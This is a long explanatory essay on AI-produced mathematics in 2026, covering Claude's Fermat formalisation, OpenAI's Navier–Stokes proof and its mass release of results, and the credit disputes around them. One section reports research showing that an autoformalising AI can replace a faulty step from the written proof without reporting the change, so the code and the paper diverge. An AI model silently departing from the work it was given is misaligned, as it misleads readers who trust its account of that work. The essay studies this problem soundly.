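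Part of the difficulty is probably that nobody has a good automatic test of whether a library is useful. Developers can train a system to write correct proofs because the kernel checks them immediately. But they may not learn whether a definition is convenient until somebody tries to use it years later. They could use an indirect test, such as rewarding short explanations from which a weaker AI can rebuild the formal proof. That would at least discourage padding, although an explanation that suits a weaker AI may not suit a person.

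### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In early September 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger formal proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a team of Claude agents formalised a proof in eleven days in August, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Buzzard, who had been leading a project to formalise the theorem since 2024, compiled the code on a 96-core machine and found that it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

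Claude made considerable use of earlier human work. It followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other. The main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. For smaller odd primes, the proof relies on the other project, in which people had already formalised the theorem for "regular" primes, those that a nineteenth-century method can handle. The first prime that method can't handle is 37, so the two parts overlap.

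The agents also reused their own results, which Gauss had done badly. According to Anthropic, the agents lost track of the project in early attempts and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia University group DAPLab (2026) helped to build. It keeps all the statements in one tree, linked by their proofs. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for results that others have already proved. Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs "are now robust enough to be built upon".

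Other people would find the code harder to reuse. Claude proved several deep theorems, including Mazur's and Ribet's, only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. A number theorist who needs another case is in much the same position as the person with matrices and `aux_17`. The files also contain about 533,000 supporting lemmas for local use, roughly eighteen for each theorem in the tree. Anthropic acknowledges that the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept".

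AI systems may not need it in that form. When Axiom's agents formalised the classification of finite simple groups that autumn, they too built partly on another team's code. If agents can keep extending one another's work outside Mathlib, Bessis's second layer could grow quickly and be quite useful to machines. Paying for a readable version would then be less urgent for companies.

The Fermat proof "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity. Buzzard was at a music festival in Wales with poor reception when Anthropic emailed him, and he took the sender for a crank. He learned the news a week later, when he went through nearly a thousand unread messages.

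In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic but wrote that mathematicians had learned essentially nothing about the theorem from the work, since he had already been 99.9 per cent sure of the proof. He was more excited about what machines might check next. Some papers in his field rely on results that are "known to the experts", and he wanted to see exactly what those results were.

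He also still had work to do, because his grant of £1 million over five years commits him to adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib. He has also promised a document that lets people explore the modern proof, a different argument from the one Claude formalised. He doubted that Anthropic would do this itself. His funder is paying for work that Bessis thought nobody would reward, and that work is just as useful even though someone else formalised the theorem first. The sphere packing team were mostly early in their careers, and had more to lose than he did if a company took the credit.

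## Navier–Stokes: a written proof and a formal proof that do not match

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each in 2000. The company released a long paper and a formal proof in Lean on the same day. The two prove the same theorem with arguments that differ in places, so Lean has confirmed the theorem but not the paper's proof of it.

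### The version OpenAI solved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. If u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure and ν the viscosity, or internal friction, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇·u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and any outside force f, such as gravity or a propeller. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Friction tends to smooth the motion, but the fluid also carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't do this, so a blowup would mark a point where the equations stop describing a real fluid.

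Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem contains four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. According to statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always keeps moving smoothly. According to C and D, there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats periodically.

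OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving, so the result does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without a force. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a readable but still incomplete proof that it can.

C is hard to prove because the force f must be smooth. Without that requirement, anyone could choose a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation and let f be whatever is left over. But f would normally become infinite too. Proving C requires a flow whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that f stays smooth, even at the moment of blowup.

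Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain how OpenAI's flow does this. It starts from a vortex that shrinks towards a point as it spins faster. When time s remains before the blowup, the core is about √s wide and slightly more than √s long, and its speed is slightly more than 1/√s. Its energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, or roughly s^(3/2) × 1/s = √s, so the energy falls to zero even as the speed becomes infinite.

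On its own, this vortex would need an infinite force in a ring-shaped region around the core. The agents cancelled most of that force with pulses, which are small, rapid waves in the fluid. The velocity in a wave averages to zero, but the wave can still carry momentum, because that depends on products of velocities, whose average can be nonzero. For example, cos x averages to 0, but cos² x averages to 1/2. The vortex amplifies each pulse until friction damps it. Pulses can carry momentum only in certain directions, so the agents had to design the vortex so that the pulses could supply the momentum it needed. Further rounds of smaller corrections shrink the remaining error until it is a smooth force.

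### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. Its staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. That proof needed no outside force acting on the fluid. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler proof and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups.

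The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to produce and check the formal proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The mathematician Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that the Navier–Stokes paper has 166 pages and the formal proof has 616,000 lines of Lean. Within a week, 25 Fields medallists had published a declaration about AI in mathematics, and the Clay Institute had said only that it was considering the announcement that the problem had "apparently been settled". OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

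### How a wrong text can come with a valid formal proof

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, warned readers not to trust the paper just because the code compiled. In the usual autoformalisation procedure they describe, an AI system receives a formal statement of the theorem and a written proof, drafts a formal proof with the text as a guide, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only that the draft proves the formal statement. If a step in the text is wrong, or merely awkward to formalise, the system can use a different step without reporting the change.

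Suppose someone wants to prove that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is less than 3 for every n. Their written proof uses a lemma that the sum never exceeds 3/2. They argue that each term after 1/4 is at most half the one before, so the terms after the first add up to at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

The lemma is false. The fraction 1/16 is more than half of 1/9, and the first seven terms already add up to about 1.512. An AI system can't prove the lemma in Lean, but it can replace it. For k ≥ 2, 1/k² is less than 1/(k − 1) − 1/k. Adding these differences cancels everything except 1 − 1/n, so the whole sum is at most 2 − 1/n. That is less than 3, and Lean accepts the proof.

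The theorem is true and the code is valid, but the text is wrong. A reader who sees that the code compiled might use the bound of 3/2 somewhere else, where the difference between 1.5 and 1.512 matters.

Bastounis and colleagues got GPT-6 Astra to make a similar substitution. They asked it to write in Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof they gave it relied on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², but it returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they gave it a correct proof of another theorem, it returned a different correct proof.

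### Where the paper and the code part

One mismatch they found in OpenAI's work is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions that repeat in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. When a derivative of such a function is undone, the lemma limits how rough the result can be. According to the paper, m + 4 derivatives of the original function are enough to control m derivatives of the result. The closest theorem in the code requires m + 5.

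Both versions treat the function as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by about kᵐ. If m + 4 derivatives of the original function are bounded, the wave's original size is at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Multiplying these together gives a bound of about 1/k³, which is small enough for the sum over all the waves to be finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets 1/k⁴. Its lemma is therefore weaker, but the theorem is unaffected because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. The paper's calculation looks right and is short enough to check by hand.

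The other mismatch is in a different argument. Building one solution that blows up doesn't prove statement C, because another solution might start in the same way and stay smooth. The paper therefore shows that two such solutions would have to be identical. One step sets a bound on how much pressure can contribute, far from the centre, to the difference between their velocities. The paper's bound depends only on the size of that difference, but the bound in the code also depends on how sharply the difference varies from place to place, so the paper's bound doesn't follow from it.

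The paper gets its estimate partly by citing a standard theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem, together with an inequality that introduces the extra derivative. The AI system may have done this because a formal proof has to include or import a proof of everything it uses, while a person writing a paper can cite a textbook.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. They examined only a small part of it in detail, because comparing the text with the code by hand was "delicate and highly time consuming". When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the passage, it explained each of the two discrepancies in about three minutes, so AI systems may at least help people find the places worth checking.

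### What compiled code tells a reader

Readers can be confident that OpenAI's theorem is true. To rely on a particular lemma in the written proof, readers can find its counterpart in the code and compare the two statements. If the statements match, the lemma is true even if the code proves it in another way. Otherwise, it needs its own check. Readers who want to reuse a method have to follow the written argument themselves.

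Bastounis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. For example, an author might define a number as the smallest n with some property, without showing that any n has it. Lean's command for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the code can compile even when the number in the text doesn't exist. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a number exists.

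This limit applies to any method that must work for every possible text, including translation by humans. Authors normally show that the numbers they define exist, so the theorem is little help in judging whether an AI system could translate a particular paper faithfully.

Meta's experience is better evidence that this is hard for current systems. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, checked the statements that Meta counted as formalised in one of the books and found none that was accurate.

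The people who formalised the Kepler conjecture also used a different proof from the one the referees had read, but they said so and declined to vouch for the original. OpenAI's released code collection, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, is described as containing formalisations of the "results" in its papers. That is accurate, but a reader could easily assume that the written proofs were formalised too. This problem did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis because its Lean code came with no written proof, as Torres (2026) points out in *No. 035*.

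### Who had the idea

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years studying blowups with an outside force, an approach that few others pursued. Their method combines infinitely many layers of flow to produce a singularity. By 2023 they had made it work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Buckmaster, of New York University, extended the method to smooth forces in a private collaboration, using Claude and OpenAI's models. They announced their results for the Euler equations and two related systems just before midnight on 7 September, twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement.

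Buckmaster said they had published early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. They had wanted more time to make the AI-written proofs readable, and he wrote that their Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop. I am sorry for this." He had put drafts into Codex throughout the project, and he said OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the new model on them. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

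He also described a tense meeting with OpenAI employees on 6 September, where he says he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*). Bubeck called his allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Forkast.

OpenAI acknowledged that the rumour behind its project turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It recognised their priority on the Euler equations with a force, and said it had offered them a joint announcement. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen their work before publication, and wrote that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". But it said that, although it was unlikely, "we cannot rule out that de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

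Outsiders cannot settle this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the wider question is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. Gamburd worries that mathematicians will start to guard their ideas. Hao Huang first heard about the sensitivity conjecture from a colleague over lunch, and people have fewer conversations like that when they fear a rumour could set ten thousand agents to work on a problem.

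Readers also use credit to find out whom to ask about a proof. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's proof to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. In September, it would have been hard for anyone to explain OpenAI's proof that way because, as far as Gamburd knew, nobody had read all of it.

Readers can also learn from it where the ideas came from, and early reports of this can be misleading. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine reported that both teams had relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Fefferman called those two the heroes of the story. When Lei and Ren worked through OpenAI's proof, they found a different mechanism, in which pulses supply momentum to a collapsing vortex. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, each flow amplifies a finer layer.

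Lei and Ren connect the pulses with older research on short waves in moving fluids and compare them with convex integration, a technique that builds unusual solutions to fluid equations from rapid oscillations. A student confused by the pulses would probably learn more from specialists in those subjects than from Martínez-Zoroa.

The different mechanism is consistent with OpenAI's statement that its proofs differ significantly from Alpöge and Buckmaster's, but it doesn't show whether their work influenced the model in some other way, such as by making a blowup with a force seem worth attempting. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa may well deserve credit for that idea even if the agents did not use their layers.

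### How far people had read by December

On 3 September, five days before the announcement, Tao used Navier–Stokes as an example of how an AI solution could damage a field. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), which summarises his posts, he imagined a company solving the problem with enormous computing power and keeping the process private, so that mathematics gained almost nothing.

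At first, readers' experiences were close to what he had feared. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said, "The paper is not written for humans" (NPR, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The Lean code was no easier. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), the Oxford computer scientist Goldberg compares reading a formal proof to following walking directions that specify every movement of each foot, which might get you to your destination without teaching you the route.

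Some specialists first tested the result against what they already knew. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol studied flows that, like OpenAI's, have a core that is symmetric about an axis and shrinks towards a point. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), they proved that such flows can't blow up under certain conditions if the force is analytic, which is a stricter requirement than smoothness. They then went through OpenAI's paper and found that, if the flow blows up as claimed, its force can't satisfy their conditions and can't be switched off completely near the singularity. This blowup therefore depends on the force, even if the force looks gentle.

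Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, set out to explain the whole proof. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, September 2026) describes how to build the vortex and adds a simpler model that makes the design of its core easier to understand. Part II covers the pulses. The two parts total more than 280 pages, well over the length of the paper they explain, and Lei and Ren claimed no original mathematics in either.

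On 27 November, Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, went further and changed the proof. OpenAI's version approximates the vortex with an infinite series of corrections. Lei and Ren replaced this series with a finite construction that leaves no error outside the part the pulses cancel, and removed several stages from the design of the vortex. They wrote the corrections to the pulses as a single equation, rather than making them repeatedly, and proved that it has a solution. They also showed that the force can be arbitrarily weak if the fluid is already moving.

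Lei and Ren could hardly have made these changes without understanding what each part of the original was for. In Tao's terms, the result had reached exposition within weeks, and digestion had begun by the end of November. Lei and Ren's simplified proof is still more than a hundred pages long, and other mathematicians will need time to check it. Those who get stuck can email them at the addresses on the first page.

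## OpenAI's release of 372 results in one day

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after announcing its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model on 372 open problems, in fields from number theory to quantum computing. Lei and Ren needed until late November to explain and simplify the Navier–Stokes proof. The October release gave specialists in dozens of other subjects similar work to do at the same time.

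### Counting the results

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 "families", roughly one per problem. The number of manuscripts soon fell from 722 to 719, which is consistent with the three OpenAI withdrew.

Within four days, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer had worked out what the release contained (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so readers could rarely check a result by substituting a few numbers, as they had with Alpöge's formula in July.

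The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced results for roughly one in eleven. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent, though the two figures may come from different sets of problems.

Leech and his co-authors also write that 42 per cent come with a complete formal proof. This is a share of manuscripts rather than of problems, based on the 300 formalised main results and 719 manuscripts reported in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Many families contain several manuscripts, and a formal proof of one doesn't cover the others. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

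By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 manuscripts and withdrawn three others over a sign error. Leech and colleagues reasonably consider repairs normal in research mathematics. But people found these mistakes in four days, after reading very little of the release, so more manuscripts are probably faulty.

Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). One exception was a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which a person edited to make it easier to read. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can pay for. Leech and his co-authors very roughly estimated the cost at $100 to $1,000, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof had cost millions. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

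### What the advisory group had asked for

OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. More than 600 people answered its request for advice on how AI companies should release mathematics.

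The group published its recommendations a week before the release, as AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It began by asking companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest of the document assumes that they will carry on. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. The group had a longer list of requests for papers that nobody understands yet, and OpenAI met some of them:

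| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| The prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average computing time |
| An account of how many similar problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Gave the number of problems attempted |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Formalised the main result of 300 manuscripts, with more to follow |
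| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, and kept earlier versions public |
| Proper citations and a conventional, readable style | Promised improvements in future releases |
| Money for human understanding, which existing non-profit bodies would distribute | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

AGMAI had also asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible, which left little time for rewriting. Many of the manuscripts are dated before the recommendations. Still, the group had pointed out that AI makes it easy to improve a first draft, and it wanted companies to do this so that mathematicians wouldn't have to. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was still looking for a community-run repository.

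### What the Unique Games theorem states

The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either one determines the other. Suppose the values are 0 to 4, with arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 4, and the constraints are x − y = 1, y − z = 1 and x − z = 3. The first two give x − z = 2, so no choice of values satisfies all three, though any two can be satisfied.

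If some choice of values satisfies every constraint, a program can find it quickly. The program tries a value for one variable, which forces the values of the variables linked to it, and so on through the chain. If this leads to a contradiction, the program tries the next value. The method fails when even a few constraints can't be satisfied, because the program can't determine which ones to ignore.

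Khot conjectured that no fast method can replace it. He proposed that for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some choice satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games where no choice satisfies more than a fraction δ. If ε and δ are both 0.01, a program only has to distinguish games that are at least 99 per cent satisfiable from games that are at most 1 per cent satisfiable. "NP-hard" means that a fast program for this task would yield fast programs for thousands of other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such programs exist. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture by giving a procedure that turns 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about logical conditions, into a unique game of one kind or the other.

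The theorem matters because it limits how well some problems can be approximated efficiently. Suppose a city wants cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera at one or both ends of every street. It can repeatedly pick a street with no camera at either end and put one at both. Any solution needs a camera at one of those ends, so this method uses at most twice the minimum. The theorem implies that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two, such as 1.99, is NP-hard. The model also proved this in a separate manuscript, without relying on the Unique Games theorem.

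### One expert's first evening with the proof

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three other computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result amid rumours of an AI proof. On the evening of the release, Moshkovitz texted her first impressions of the proof to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who posted them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

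The proof came with a Lean certificate, so she was reading to learn how it worked, not to find errors in the theorem. She thought the paper was "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI. Many of the citations were irrelevant. The text mentioned earlier work without explaining how it could apply here, given known results that rule out certain approaches. A specialist who knows those results will immediately want to know how the new proof gets round them, and a human author would normally expect that question.

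Her main difficulty was with the code at the centre of the proof. In this field, a code records a value as a long table of bits that a program can test by reading very few of them. The standard one, the long code, records a value from 1 to k by answering every possible yes/no question about it, such as "is it even?" or "is it 1 or 4?". Each question can be written as a string of k bits, its answers for the values 1 to k, so the table for the value 3 gives the third bit of every string.

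A noise test picks a random string, flips each of its bits with some small probability and checks whether the table gives the same answer for both strings. If the probability is 1 per cent, a genuine table fails 1 per cent of the time, because only one bit affects its answer. A table that gives the majority value of the bits fails about 6 per cent of the time when k is large, because a few flips can change a narrow majority. A separate condition rules out tables that always give the same answer. Each such comparison can become a constraint in a game, which is how the code links an NP-hard problem to a unique game.

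Two numbers describe such a test. Its completeness is how often genuine tables pass, and its soundness is how often a table far from genuine can pass. Readers would hope to find both in one statement, but the paper scatters the claims behind them. Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra for the two numbers, and it put them together from those claims.

The model had invented a recursive construction, which Moshkovitz called "alien craziness", instead of using the long code or the short code, a smaller version of the long code that keeps only some of the questions. She still thought there might be a proof based on the half-space code, which she considers natural. If someone finds that proof, it may become the standard one, much as Marchal's way of cutting up space replaced the original in the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

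Tao had worried that AI-written mathematics would become too smooth. Moshkovitz had the opposite problem with this paper, which was full of what Tao calls artificial friction, such as bad organisation. These texts were from a single evening, and a human proof of this importance might have confused her at first too. But she could have emailed a human author. She had no access to the model that wrote the proof, and Astra could only read the paper as she did, though faster.

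The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. By late November, he assumed that the AI companies' solutions were correct, but he still predicted that it might take years to understand them.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Readers made faster progress with the release's new algorithm for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method needs n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices, because each of the n² entries in the answer is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on large matrices if each is divided into a 2 × 2 grid of blocks, and repeating it to multiply the blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81.

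The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that the work of multiplying two n × n matrices can approach. Over several decades, people had reduced the best known upper bound on ω to about 2.37. OpenAI's October manuscript lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, by a completely different approach. Doubling n multiplies the work by eight with the usual method, by seven with Strassen's and by about 4.8 with an exponent of 9/4.

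Outside researchers have since re-proved the October result, as Andreas Maier reported that November in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had written that a theorem becomes established partly through mathematicians restating its proof in their own terms. This was probably easier here because specialists had spent half a century comparing and improving matrix multiplication algorithms, so they had many to compare a new one with.

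On 24 November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Such a proof has to rule out every possible method, including those that nobody has thought of. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never shared their confidence, but had not expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Maier reports that the exponent has been formalised in Lean. Human readers had no earlier proof of this kind to compare it with, and by early December they had had the paper for less than two weeks.

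Another paper of the same date shows that a result can be out of date by the time readers have mastered it. In October the model had found a slightly faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves. The standard algorithm takes about N log N steps for N numbers, and the model replaced the factor log N with log N raised to a power just below 1. Seven weeks later, in November, OpenAI lowered that power to about 1/2 and proved that this is the best possible with linear operations.

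### Who chose what to read

Most people seem to have started with problems they already knew. Xiaolei Wu woke to several messages with the same PDF attached. Wu looked first at the group theory section, found almost all the field's major open problems there, and only later turned to topology. Wu's account is in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection that the blog Proofs and Prompts began two days after the release.

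Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the release, which is to replace a manifold (a space that looks ordinary close up) with a layered object from ergodic theory. The trick and two papers that developed it appeared in the model's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. A reader with that background can explain to others in a few sentences how a proof works, while someone without it would probably have to work through the details.

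Others made guides to the results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, covers 103 families and 188 papers, about a quarter of the manuscripts, mainly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics. The number theorist Frank Calegari posted a short digest of some of the results within two days. It included the 199-page proof that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, which he called "a very strong intermediate result". That paper was well placed to attract readers. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Somebody outside OpenAI soon repeated the check, and a follow-up paper appeared within days.

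The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is harder to check. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long, but it depends on two other new results in the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. Anyone who wants to be sure of the theorem has to read those papers too, or wait for someone else to read them.

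In 2019, readers of Aaronson's blog discussed Huang's proof in the comments, where they asked questions and improved the argument. By November 2026, he could no longer write about every major result, as he explained in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He made an exception for that conjecture because his name was on it. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, on the same day, that a quantity called the permanent has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. Aaronson noted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the two proofs gave different bounds. Anthropic's bound is stronger, but readers may still learn more from OpenAI's proof.

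It is hard to know which manuscripts nobody has read, because people seldom mention the papers they skipped. Manuscripts on special cases of little-known problems are the most likely to have gone unread.

### A rough estimate of the reading time

The figures below are meant only to show the scale of the expert time needed to read the whole release. All of them are guesses except the number of manuscripts.

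If the 719 manuscripts average 40 pages, they total about 29,000 pages. Aaronson read Huang's page-and-a-half proof in half an hour, or about 20 minutes a page. That is fast for a hard proof, and two hours a page may be more realistic. At these rates, having two people read each manuscript would take between 19,000 and 115,000 hours in total. For comparison, the model's successful runs took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro.

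If 3,000 people know enough to read at least one of the papers closely, and each can spare five hours a week for other people's results, together they have about 750,000 hours a year. The release would take up between 3 and 15 per cent of that, so on these assumptions there are enough hours in total.

The reading can't be divided among all mathematicians, because a specialist in one field can't do much to help check proofs in another. Henry Wilton, one of the contributors to *100+ reactions*, cared a lot about at least thirteen of the problems. Thirteen problems with the average number of manuscripts each would come to about 1,000 pages, which would take one reader between 330 and 2,000 hours. Wilton expected "months of work", which fits if he read full-time. At five hours a week, it would take between fifteen months and nearly eight years.

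Speed is the other difficulty. OpenAI started training the model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and published the results 39 days later. If one company released as much every 39 days, reading a year's releases would take between a quarter of the hours available in that year and nearly one and a half times those hours, not counting papers written by people.

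Formal proofs reduce these figures for readers who only want to know whether a theorem is true, since they can compare the formal statement with the original problem and let Lean check the proof. Formal proofs save much less time for readers who want to learn the method, but AI can help them too. Moshkovitz got a usable statement of the noise test from Astra, and would probably have needed much longer to assemble it herself. Nobody has measured how much time such help saves across a whole paper, so the lower figure may still be too high.

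### Excitement, alarm and some proposals

Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said of one proof that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" (The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026)). Tim Santens had thought of the zeta function result as complete science fiction. Sauer was stunned and concluded that mathematicians must broaden their idea of what they do, instead of retreating to whatever still seems uniquely human. Nicholas Williams was sad that problem-solving ability would no longer set mathematicians apart, and insisted that human understanding must remain the goal. Henry Bradford worried most about how young people would now enter the subject.

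Wilton was the angriest of them. He argued that open problems are a resource built up over decades or centuries, which gives a field structure and long-term goals, and OpenAI had used up hundreds of them at once. It also named no authors and submitted nothing to journals, which Wilton thought made it impossible for the community to digest the results. That claim goes too far, because people digested the unit distance result within weeks through blogs and preprints. But nine mathematicians had reworked that proof before OpenAI announced it, and nobody had done the same for most of these papers. Wilton's complaint about problems as a resource is harder to answer. Thurston had deliberately held back theorems he could prove so that others would have something to work on, which OpenAI did not do in October.

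Some of the proposals since then would make the proofs easier to read. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, draws on a doctoral thesis about how programmers understand code to suggest that AI systems could search for a shorter version of a proof, with length measured relative to a shared library. Anything already in the library would add nothing to the length, and a new definition would be worth adding if it replaced a passage that keeps recurring. A proof with a familiar code would then count as shorter than one that has to build a strange code from scratch, which fits part of what Moshkovitz noticed. The strange code would add little length once it was in the library and other proofs used it. Length wouldn't capture her other complaints, though, because explaining how a proof avoids a known impossibility result makes it longer.

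In late October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. Their recommendations, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), include connected and curated repositories, new formats for exposition, and large collaborations that give participants credit for their work. With a curated repository, a specialist could at least find out which papers somebody else has already explained. OpenAI's promised workshops could help by paying people to read. Neither will quickly produce more experts in a subject that only twenty people know well, because those twenty would have to train them.

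## The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines of checked code and no paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released a Lean library and a four-page note, but no paper. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had come with a paper, although readers complained about it. Volunteers established within a day that Alpöge's proof is correct, although nobody at the time, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

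### Primes and the zeros of a function

Bernhard Riemann wrote an eight-page memoir in 1859 about how many primes there are below a given number. He used the zeta function, which starts out as a sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

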